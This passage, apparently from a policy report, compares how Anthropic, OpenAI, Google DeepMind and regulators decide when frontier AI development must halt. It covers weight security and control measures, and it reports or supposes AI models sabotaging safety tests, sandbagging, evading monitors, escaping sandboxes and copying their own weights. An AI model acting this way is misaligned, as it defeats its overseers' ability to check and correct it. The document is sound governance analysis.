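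OpenAI's treatment of harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to interfere in elections, may fall short of the Code, which requires tiers for this and three other risks. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for manipulation, arguing that monitoring after release deals with such risks better than testing before it. OpenAI may be right about that, and the full version of the document it gives the AI Office may contain tiers, but the public cannot tell from the published version at what point manipulation would keep a model off the market.

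The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI presents material changes to this board and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight", and publishes them within 30 days of making them. It could therefore change a rule and act under the new version before publishing the change.

### California, New York and Illinois

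California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. SB 53 does not set a level of risk at which the developer must stop.

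SB 53 still requires a company to follow its own framework. If a company writes that it will not deploy a model without certain safeguards and then does so, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could do it much more harm. A company that writes "may" instead of "will" is under no such duty, because SB 53 enforces only what the company has committed to do. A company can also change its commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

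In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and appear to have removed the ban. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents to the state.

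The ban would have allowed a court to decide that a model's risk was unacceptable, a judgment that every company framework leaves to the developer. Courts apply a standard of reasonable care to other dangerous products, and the draft's term "unreasonable risk" is at least as clear as the companies' own phrases, such as "sufficiently minimize". Developers could still fairly have complained that the term gave them no clear limit.

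| Rule | Who sets the limit on risk? | When must a developer stop? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 4 | The developer | When it judges the risk unacceptable | None for breaking the Code itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission, case by case | When the Commission requests that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
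| California's SB 53 | The developer | When its own framework requires it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | When its own framework requires it | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 should also be judged by whether it forbids deployment or development at some level of risk. Only a clause like that would require a developer to stop when its own framework does not. Duties to publish a framework, report incidents or let auditors in make a developer's conduct easier to check, but they don't require it to stop.

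A law that enforces a company's promises also gives the company a reason to promise less, or to put its stronger promises in a document the law doesn't cover. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one that is "for real". OpenAI also wrote a separate framework for California, so breaking the Critical rule in its Preparedness Framework would not clearly violate the California one. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a promise the company never meant to keep.

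California is already using other laws to challenge how OpenAI develops its models. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of failing to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was safe. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. No court has ruled on the allegations.

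Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. Such an order could restrict work inside the company, whereas SB 53 restricts that work only if the company's own framework does. If the state wins on its claim that OpenAI misled the public, companies' other safety promises will also carry legal risk, no matter which document contains them. Companies might respond by keeping those promises or by making fewer.

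### The November 2026 proposals

In November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed thresholds that no company could cross without sufficient safeguards. Amodei outlined US legislation in the essay announcing Anthropic's pretraining delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists among his proposals a government power to block unsafe models, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that considers the plan self-serving, says it would let the government block training and internal deployment as well as release. Neither the AI Act nor the laws of California and New York clearly give governments that power.

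OpenAI's version began with a 22 November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone". He did not specify the first limit, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would be a poor trigger by itself. Pachocki accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning,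 InfoCom reports. OpenAI also leaves open what part governments would play, although in September it had asked for a requirement that models pass evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

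## Weight security as a condition for further training

Of all the safeguards in these frameworks, security against theft gives a developer the best reason to stop training as well as release. If the misuse filters are late, the developer can keep outsiders from using the model until they are ready. But thieves can steal the model before release, and their copy comes without the developer's filters, account bans or monitoring. Training software also saves copies of the weights during a run, so thieves could take a valuable copy well before the run ends.

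Pausing the next training run doesn't protect the model a company already has. In the two-month case, the finished model stays on poorly defended servers whether or not the larger run begins. A pause only prevents a second, probably more dangerous model from being stored there too. A security rule therefore has to cover both the stored weights and the next model. Anthropic's policy covered both between October 2024 and February 2026, in more detail than its rivals' frameworks.

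### Anthropic's comparison rule

Until ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic had to protect a stored model with interim measures or delete its weights. In 2024, Anthropic also committed not to train any model with "comparable or greater capabilities" in the meantime, and it kept this rule in version 2.2 of its framework. A new model counted as comparable if it had at least as much effective compute as the stored one. Anthropic planned to measure this by the new model's performance on relevant material, such as coding and science.

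Suppose Anthropic has finished model A and is pretraining model B. A took 10 units of computing power. B has a budget of 20 units, and better methods make each unit as effective as two of A's.

1. Anthropic tests A and cannot show that it is far enough below the weapons threshold. A now requires ASL-3 security, which will take two more months, so Anthropic moves A's weights to an isolated network.
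2. B has used 3 units, which gives it an effective compute of 6, or 0.6 times A's. Training continues.
3. B reaches 5 units and an effective compute of 10, level with A. Anthropic pauses the run with three-quarters of the budget unspent.
4. The ASL-3 security standard is ready. Anthropic must still establish that it is sufficient for B, which will finish with four times A's effective compute.
5. If it is sufficient, training resumes, even if the misuse filters are still unfinished.

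Testing whether a half-trained model can help someone make a weapon is hard. Under the rule, Anthropic only has to establish that the model is as capable as one it already treats as dangerous. The pause is also stricter than the rule for stored weights, because the pretraining clause mentions only the full standard and no interim substitute.

But the "1x" comparison was less exact than it sounds. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question. The rule also covered only pretraining, although a model can gain dangerous abilities later. B could finish pretraining at 0.9 times A's effective compute, never trigger the pause, and then overtake A through better RL. Anthropic might not discover this until its next full assessment, which was due after six months of such improvements.

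A pause under this rule could have been long, because the standard was demanding. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states using untargeted methods. It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected the work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees and planned to have outside experts test the defences.

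### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 security on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the range of attackers the standard covered. Version 2.0 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version, which Anthropic described as a "minor revision", excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

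In version 2.2, Anthropic defined "sophisticated" to cover anyone, regardless of skill, who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. The standard therefore still had to prevent theft by someone in the sales department, but not by an engineer who worked on those systems. Anthropic did not define the systems or say how many people could get access to them.

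Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements". "Quietly" is only partly fair, since Anthropic recorded the change on its policy page and gave its reasons in the changelog. His complaint about the timing is stronger. If Anthropic could not have met the old standard, its rules would have required interim protection for Opus 4 and a pause in pretraining any model as capable. Nothing public shows whether it would have failed, and after the amendment Anthropic no longer had to determine this.

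Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security:

- For weapons, the danger is that large numbers of people get an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the filters on many requests, than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much.
- For automated research, the danger is mainly that AI systems sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

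The reply on weapons underestimates the harm one thief could do. An employee who posted the weights online would immediately give everyone a model without safeguards. Such a theft may well be less likely than a jailbreak, but it would be much harder to reverse, since Anthropic can patch a jailbreak but could not recall copies of the weights.

The reply on research is also odd because the policy required only two things at that threshold, ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals. If theft hardly matters there, it is unclear why Anthropic required protection against it.

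Critics also doubted that Anthropic met the narrower standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to the corporate espionage teams that Anthropic still promised to withstand. Part of the dispute concerns the companies whose computers run Anthropic's models. One critic inferred from a brief reply by Anthropic that it counts executives at those companies as sophisticated insiders, which would mean the standard does not cover them. That reading is not obvious from the policy, which lists "internal employees".

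### What version 3 left of the rule

Version 2.2 also required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop state-backed thieves, for future models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic had not yet defined that standard or written a pause rule for it, but presented the requirement as its own.

Anthropic's current policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can automate research or replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the old policy presented some of the current industry recommendations as unilateral commitments. A clear example is the commitment to make models that can automate research secure against state attackers.

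Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it has dropped the comparison rule. If its security falls below the level described in its latest Risk Report, the company must report the change and make a strong attempt to keep any lasting change from significantly raising the risk, but it doesn't have to pause a training run.

Poor security can still force a delay if Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead. Without a clear lead, a security pause is normally voluntary.

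The recommendations are stricter about insiders than ASL-3 was. For automated research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be secure even against malicious employees with the most access, whom it excluded from ASL-3's scope in 2025. This is consistent with its earlier reasoning, which concerned less capable models, but it also means that Anthropic had postponed solving the insider problem.

### The other security requirements

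| Document | Security expected | What stops if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | ASL-3 standard | Pretraining of any model at least as capable |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | ASL-3 protections or better; SL4 recommended to the industry | Nothing automatically |
| OpenAI, High | A list of security practices | Probably release; no clause stops training |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified in version 2 | Development |
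| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Level 2+, 3 or 4, depending on the threshold | Development and release by implication, unless the company finds its security adequate anyway |
| EU Code | Enough to keep the risk acceptable | Development and release, if the company judges the risk unacceptable |

OpenAI specifies the security practices required at High, but not which attackers they should be able to stop. The practices include layered defences, strictly limited access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. An auditor can check these more easily than a claim to withstand a crime syndicate, but a capable state could still steal the weights of a company that had adopted them all.

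No clause requires training to stop if these controls are late. But a serious gap should at least delay the release, because the Safeguards Report has to match each route to severe harm with safeguards and security controls.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for models that can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which it introduced in April 2026. This level adds measures such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and simulated attacks to RAND's SL2, to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government.

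Google DeepMind doesn't call for stronger security for models that could help people build weapons because it thinks those who would benefit most, people with few or moderate resources, are unlikely to be able to steal them. This overlooks the possibility that a more skilled group could steal the weights and sell or publish them. For models that could help with cyberattacks, the company accepts that well-resourced states might want them, but judges that automated defences and the harm to innovation weigh against stronger security.

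Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ security, but falling short of it does not by itself halt training. The company may continue with weaker security if it judges that security adequate, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the attention to insiders and says the company "commits to a higher security standard", though "recommends" would be more accurate.

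Each signatory to the EU's Code of Practice chooses which attackers its security should withstand, but these must include insiders. Under Commitment 4, a signatory must stop development if weak security makes a model's risk unacceptable. As written, this is as strong as Anthropic's old rule, and it also covers RL runs. But Anthropic's rule set a definite point at which to pause, whereas a signatory to the Code must pause only after it concludes that its own security is inadequate.

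### Security when rivals are easier to rob

Google DeepMind believes its recommended security levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief needs only one of them and will choose the easiest target. A company that stops training to improve its security loses time, and the thief steals a model from another company instead.

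This argument holds only if rivals' weights are nearly certain to be stolen, not merely if rivals have worse security. Suppose four companies have such models and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 34%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls to about 28%, which is a worthwhile gain. But if the other three each face a 90% risk, the same improvement achieves almost nothing, because the chance of at least one theft stays above 99.9%.

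Real thefts are not independent, because a state that finds one company too difficult can turn to the next. The gain in the first case would therefore be smaller than six points. But a disgruntled engineer can usually steal only from their own employer, so protection against insiders keeps much of its value whatever rivals do. This makes Anthropic's exclusion of insiders harder to defend. Protection against a model that might copy its own weights out of the company likewise keeps much of its value, because a rival's poor security does not make that escape harmless. Google DeepMind also expects security to reduce this danger.

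The argument also assumes that rivals have comparable models. If one company is six months ahead, nobody can steal an equivalent model from anyone else during that time, so its security matters most. And if every company accepts whatever security its rivals have, as Google DeepMind's exception allows, none has a reason to improve first.

The argument has more force against a long pause than against spending on security. If a careless rival will have an equally dangerous model in two months, a six-month halt keeps such a model away from thieves for only two months, because they could then steal the rival's. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible safety regime would need to defend their weights only against the strongest attackers outside it, not against one another, which would make common rules less expensive to follow. No such regime exists yet, so for now a company with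 close and careless rivals has a reasonable case for a shorter pause, but not for leaving its own weights easy to steal.

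## Misuse and misalignment: when a stop covers internal development

A company can limit misuse by withholding a model and guarding its weights, because both measures keep dangerous people away from it. But a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could cause harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. Neither measure would prevent that, which is the main reason for a halt provision to cover internal development as well as release.

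### The argument for a separate stop

The argument runs as follows:

1. Misuse needs a person who wants to cause harm and can get at the model. That person is nearly always a customer or a thief, so a company can contain the danger by postponing release and protecting the weights.
2. A misaligned model needs no such person. If it is capable enough and has enough access, it can do harm during training or internal use.
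3. Some of that harm would be irreversible, or hidden from the people who later decide on release.
4. A check at release therefore comes too late, and the company needs a rule that can stop internal use and sometimes training.

Employees can also misuse a model, which complicates the first premise. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind judged that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to address this danger. Outsiders can't check that judgement, but employees are few and identifiable, so the premise holds well enough.

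The second premise became easier to accept in 2026. In August, OpenAI linked the growing risks of capable AI systems partly to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which involved no customer. The incident doesn't prove that the agents had a hidden plan, but the argument depends only on a model going beyond its instructions in a place where it can do damage.

For the third premise, Anthropic describes the most likely near-term case in version 3.4 of its policy. An AI system that a developer uses extensively could manipulate how its successors are trained, or the evidence about whether they are safe. Suppose a model helps write a safety test and secretly makes it easier to pass. Its successor then passes, and the people reviewing the release see a good result from a compromised test, so the release check is unreliable as well as late.

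The conclusion is stronger for internal use than for training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text and does not act on anything, so misalignment is a reason to stop only if the company could not contain the finished model. During an RL run, the model may write programs and use tools, so it can do harm before the run ends. METR's point that developers can correct deceptive alignment only during training is another reason to check early.

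None of this applies to a model too weak to do serious damage. Anthropic accepts that a developer's first argument about sabotage risk can be simple and based mostly on what the model cannot do.

### Restricting use and protecting safety research

One reply is that a company can restrict internal use without stopping training. It can keep the model away from security systems and the code that trains its successor, cut off its internet access and monitor its actions. This is a good answer for pretraining, but for RL runs it works only if the company can contain the model. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's test agents found ways out of its research systems. The restriction also limits the use that a developer values most, building the next model faster, so a company that is allowed to waive it will often be tempted to.

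Another reply is that a stop delays the safety research that needs the model. Researchers can't fully study how a new model deceives its overseers without running it. Anthropic also argues that a developer pausing alone would lose its ability to do such research. This is a good reason to exempt safety work from a halt, as OpenAI did in the 2023 beta of its framework.

Studying a suspect model requires much less trust in it than letting it do research. Scientists can study the model on an isolated system, but if it writes the experiments and analyses the results, it has the access it needs to sabotage the work. Anthropic warns that by the time AI systems can automate research, they may be doing much of the analysis behind a developer's risk assessment, and that the developer should allow for the possibility that these systems have manipulated the evidence. An exemption for safety research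 should therefore not let a suspect model do that research unsupervised.

Despite the replies, a narrower rule still holds. A company should stop internal uses that give a suspect model sensitive access, and stop RL runs it can't contain. The case for stopping pretraining is weaker.

Changing one fact in the two-month case shows how the frameworks compare with that rule. Suppose the testers find that the new model can get round the company's basic monitoring, and they can't tell whether it would ever try. Several hundred programmers are already using it, some of them to work on the code that will train its successor. Postponing next week's launch would not reduce the risk from this internal use.

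### Anthropic: from a required case to a risk report

Starting with version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic's framework required the company to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, a threshold called AI R&D-4. In it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them.

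The policy was less clear about what would stop if Anthropic could not make the case. Anthropic's general promise not to deploy dangerous models without adequate measures covered use by its own staff, so on a natural reading its researchers would have lost access to the model. But the detailed rule for pausing pretraining concerned only security, so pretraining could have resumed before the case was finished. Anthropic never had to settle the question because, up to the time it replaced the policy in February 2026, it found that no model had crossed the threshold.

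The current policy has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A system meets it if people rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that later leads to catastrophe. This is an improvement in one respect, because a model could reach the threshold well before it could replace a researcher.

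The required response is weaker. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, which is close to the old affirmative case. For its own models, it plans to describe their capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to meet the recommended standard but won't guarantee it, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which is the danger the standard is meant to control.

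The reports cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. They always cover models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days.

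In the changed case, Anthropic might therefore have to publish an analysis within a month, but its programmers could keep using the model in the meantime. Appendix A's promises to delay would not prevent this, since they apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research.

### Google DeepMind: a rule for high-risk internal use

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, set out two misalignment levels. A model reached the first if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that the company could not rule out a serious loss of human control. It reached the second if the company still could not rule this out when monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. The company called the section "illustrative only" and set no criteria for acceptable risk at either level. It suggested automated monitoring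 of the model's reasoning as a safeguard for the first level, but suggested only research for the second.

In Version 3.1, Google DeepMind made the first level a Tracked Capability Level, with almost the same wording, and removed the second. The company now promises to periodically assess the misalignment risk from a model at the tracked level and to add safeguards if the risk from internal use would be unacceptable without them. High-risk internal deployment may begin only after the company's governance body has accepted the remaining risk.

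The company also changed which internal uses need approval. In version 3.0, the rule for models that speed up AI research applied to "large scale" internal deployment. Version 3.1 refers instead to "high-risk" deployment, meaning uses that could enable a severe threat, such as automating AI research or building internal security infrastructure. This is a better test because a few engineers who let a model rewrite the company's access controls could do more damage than thousands who use it to summarise meetings.

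The approval rule has two weaknesses. First, Google DeepMind can accept a model at the tracked level if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. But a model reaches this level partly because it can work out the details of its own situation, so it may recognise a test and behave well during it. Second, the full capability assessment isn't due until the first external deployment, and staff may have been using the model for months by then.

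Google DeepMind writes that it requires safeguards against misalignment for external and high-risk internal deployment, but "not further development". The rule therefore does not cover training, which depends only on adequate security. In the changed case, the programmers working on training code would need approval to continue, those doing ordinary work probably would not, and the larger training run could start.

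### OpenAI: the gap below Critical

OpenAI's Critical rule covers internal work most clearly, because it applies during development. OpenAI says its approach at the Critical level must be robust to misaligned models as well as malicious people. Below Critical, the protection depends on the category of risk.

A model reaches High for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI treats this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. But at High it requires only security controls, which do little about an assistant that sabotages its assigned work.

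OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. It reasons that a model that is skilled at hacking and can work alone for long periods might break out of its sandbox or disable its monitors, and the company could then lose track of every other risk. That is a good reason to include cybersecurity, but a model could also undermine a company from inside without hacking. It could bias an analysis or leave a subtle error in a safety test using only the access its users gave it.

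*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to internal misalignment but objects that only the cyber category triggers these safeguards. This is true of the main table of requirements. But a second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, would require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is at High in any category and can carry out a long harmful plan without human direction. OpenAI lists this report as a "potential response", so it is not a firm commitment.

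The same commentary calls OpenAI's suggested safeguards against misalignment inadequate. Some are much better than others. Testing a model and reviewing its past behaviour can support a claim that it has good values, but may not reveal a misaligned model that behaves well when it suspects a test. A better check is for testers to train a deliberately hostile agent, or act as one themselves, and see whether the monitors catch it, because the result doesn't depend on the real model being honest. OpenAI also suggests "canary" tests, in which a model faces a simpler version of the security controls. If the model can't escape from that version, the company has some reason to trust the full one.

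In the changed case, the programmers' access would depend on the model's hacking ability. If the model were at High for cybersecurity, its use by several hundred people would probably count as large-scale and require safeguards against misalignment. If it were at High only for self-improvement, or below High in every category, no general rule would require OpenAI to take it away from them. Training could continue in either case, as long as OpenAI did not expect the model to reach Critical.

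OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond this text. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI's November stage reviews also apply before internal deployment.

### Measuring automated research

Most of these rules depend on knowing how much AI contributes to AI research, and nobody has found a reliable way to measure it. By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to rule out AI R&D-4. Because a researcher's job is not a fixed list of tasks, a model might pass every coding test and still fail to notice that an experiment is pointless, and staff can reasonably disagree about whether such a model could do the job.

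Anthropic had already partly addressed the problem. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was sensible, because a company that can't tell whether it needs the evidence should collect it anyway. But the commitment did not specify what Anthropic would stop if a report was unfavourable.

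The replacement threshold, based on the pace of progress, has been no easier to define. Version 3.0 was unclear about whether doubling the pace meant doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April but had to revise the threshold again in July.

The main difficulty is that Anthropic has to compare its actual progress with the progress it would have made without significant help from AI. It can't measure the second directly, because all its researchers have AI tools. A small error in this estimate can change the result. METR put the speed-up at 1.97 times, below the required 2. If the estimate of progress without AI was 1.5% too high, the true speed-up was 2.

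The evidence also tends to come late. A model reaches Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research only when it "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, so the company has to take the risk before it can confirm that the model has reached the threshold. It is reasonable for Google DeepMind to rely partly on its own experience, because outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does, though they may put more effort into misusing a model than its testers do. The company's own results should therefore be a good guide to what the model can do, but they come from the internal use that the rule is supposed to control. Alert thresholds can give an earlier warning, though they don't trigger a stop.

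Models may also hide what they can do. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and proposes either finding a test that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. The second option is safer for a halt provision because the company can act without first proving that the model is hiding something.

A company could avoid much of this difficulty by tying the stop to how it uses a model. Managers can find out whether a model is changing training code without human review, even if they don't know whether it has doubled the pace of research. Google DeepMind's definition of high-risk deployment and Anthropic's reference to "large-scale, fully autonomous research" both describe how a model is used, but Anthropic uses its wording only to decide what to include in a report. Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research,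 with less demanding safeguards, but it has not yet done so.

### Which rules would stop internal development

| Rule | Trigger | Effect on internal use | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Model can do an entry-level researcher's work | Stops without a case on misalignment, on a natural reading | Unclear |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Model could plausibly carry out serious sabotage | None; Anthropic reports on the risk | None |
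| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Model can evade basic oversight, or speeds up or automates AI research | High-risk uses wait for approval | None, if security is adequate |
| OpenAI, High for cybersecurity | Model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | Large-scale use waits for safeguards against misalignment | None, if security is adequate |
| OpenAI, High for self-improvement | Model acts as a strong assistant to every researcher | None, if security is adequate | None, if security is adequate |
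| OpenAI, Critical | Model reaches Critical in any category, or OpenAI expects it to | Stops without adequate safeguards | Stops without adequate safeguards |

Of these three developers, only OpenAI has a current framework that unconditionally requires training to stop because of misalignment, and only at the Critical level. Google DeepMind can stop the most dangerous internal uses earlier. Anthropic has no such rule for misalignment alone, and its promise to delay once AI can automate research depends on its competitors. Meta's 2026 framework may also cover this case, since it includes loss of human control and can bar further development before release.

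All these triggers depend on what a model can do or how the company uses it, and none is a finding that the model has deceived or disobeyed its developer. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. That framework sets out a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, but a developer can disclose a problem while training continues. If a company caught a model sabotaging a safety test, none of the three safety frameworks would require it to stop training the model for that alone, provided the company's security was adequate and, at OpenAI, the model was below Critical. OpenAI's September guidelines, which are separate from its safety framework, could stop an RL run in that situation.

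## Measures short of a full halt

A company that finds a danger before its safeguards are ready has many options besides stopping all work on the model. Most frameworks provide for several partial measures, and developers used them often in 2026. The table lists eight, roughly in order of how much they burden the company.

| Measure | Framework | What the framework provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
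| More testing | OpenAI, version 2 | Deeper tests if a model "may possess or may be nearing" Critical capability | Safety Advisory Group |
| Interim safeguards | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Substitutes that give "the same level of assurance" as the full standard | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Release to vetted users only | OpenAI, version 2 | Release on the argument that only trustworthy people have access | Chief executive |
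| Removal of selected capabilities | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Blocked answers, or a weaker model for one subject, as an interim safeguard | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Hold on general release | OpenAI, version 2 | No deployment of a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chief executive |
| Limits on internal use | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "High-risk" internal deployment waits for approval | "The appropriate governance function" |
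| Withdrawal of a released model | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic will "de-deploy the model" and offer a weaker one | No separate approver |
| Deletion of weights | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic will "delete model weights" | No separate approver |

More expensive measures don't necessarily protect the public better. Withholding a release can cost a company a great deal of revenue, but it doesn't stop a model from sabotaging research inside the company. Barring the model from a few sensitive internal jobs costs much less and addresses that danger directly.

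More testing is the least demanding response, but it reduces risk only if the company acts on the results, because testing alone leaves the model as dangerous as before. The "additional protocols" that Google DeepMind once accepted in place of a hold were therefore a weak substitute.

A developer can also use vetting to give trusted users a model with fewer safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for a "tiered access system" under which it would check a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its project before relaxing the standard protections. Safety testers, for example, may need a model that answers questions it would refuse from the public. Anthropic called the vetting a "compensating control", meaning that it would make up for the protections removed.

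### Anthropic's sequence in version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy arranged the partial measures in a sequence, for cases where a model's ASL-3 safeguards were not ready in time.

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler than the full standard but gave equal assurance. To prevent misuse, Anthropic might block some answers, switch users to a weaker model for one subject, or make its monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, it might move the weights to an isolated network. As with their other decisions, neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust had a vote.
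2. If interim measures could not control the risk of misuse, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold.
3. If interim measures could not control the risk of theft, Anthropic would delete the weights.

The pause in pretraining was separate from this sequence.

The policy named no one to approve the second and third steps, because they followed automatically if the first failed. But the same two officers judged whether the first step had failed, so they could avoid a withdrawal by finding the interim measures good enough.

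In the two-month case, the company might start by blocking every answer about biology. The launch could then go ahead, though a student asking about cell division would get no help. If testers found a prompt that got around the block, the company would have to improve the block or cancel the launch. Because version 2.2 counted employees' use as deployment, the company would also have to move its several hundred programmers back to the previous model, unless access controls and monitoring made their use of the new one safe enough.

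Deletion is much harder to imagine because, although the clause was a firm promise, Anthropic would almost always have had a cheaper way to comply. The missing security would be ready in two months, and until then the company could keep the weights on offline drives in a guarded room. Destroying a model that was so expensive to train would make sense only if even that was unsafe. Deletion would also come too late if someone had already copied the weights.

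Anthropic dropped the sequence when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. As a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, it may still have to withdraw or recall a model.

### The limits on Astra's cyber features

OpenAI limited its internal use of Astra and restricted the model's release. In August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI began monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, during all of its work as an agent. The monitors could alert security staff to interrupt anything dangerous. OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier work, since an agent could escape from their computers as well as from OpenAI's.

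The restriction on release began on 3 September and covered only Astra's most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers was exempt, and other customers could use the rest of the model as OpenAI rolled it out. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may offer such functions more widely once its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of doing so. OpenAI was still relying on vetting two months later, when it gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, another model it rated Critical.

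Cybersecurity is the strongest case for this kind of release. The skill that lets an attacker break into a hospital's network also lets the hospital's engineers find and repair the flaw. If OpenAI had withheld the functions from everyone, defenders would also have had to wait. OpenAI wants such models to help defenders "identify and address vulnerabilities before attackers do", and a short head start for vetted defenders serves that aim better than a general release or a complete hold.

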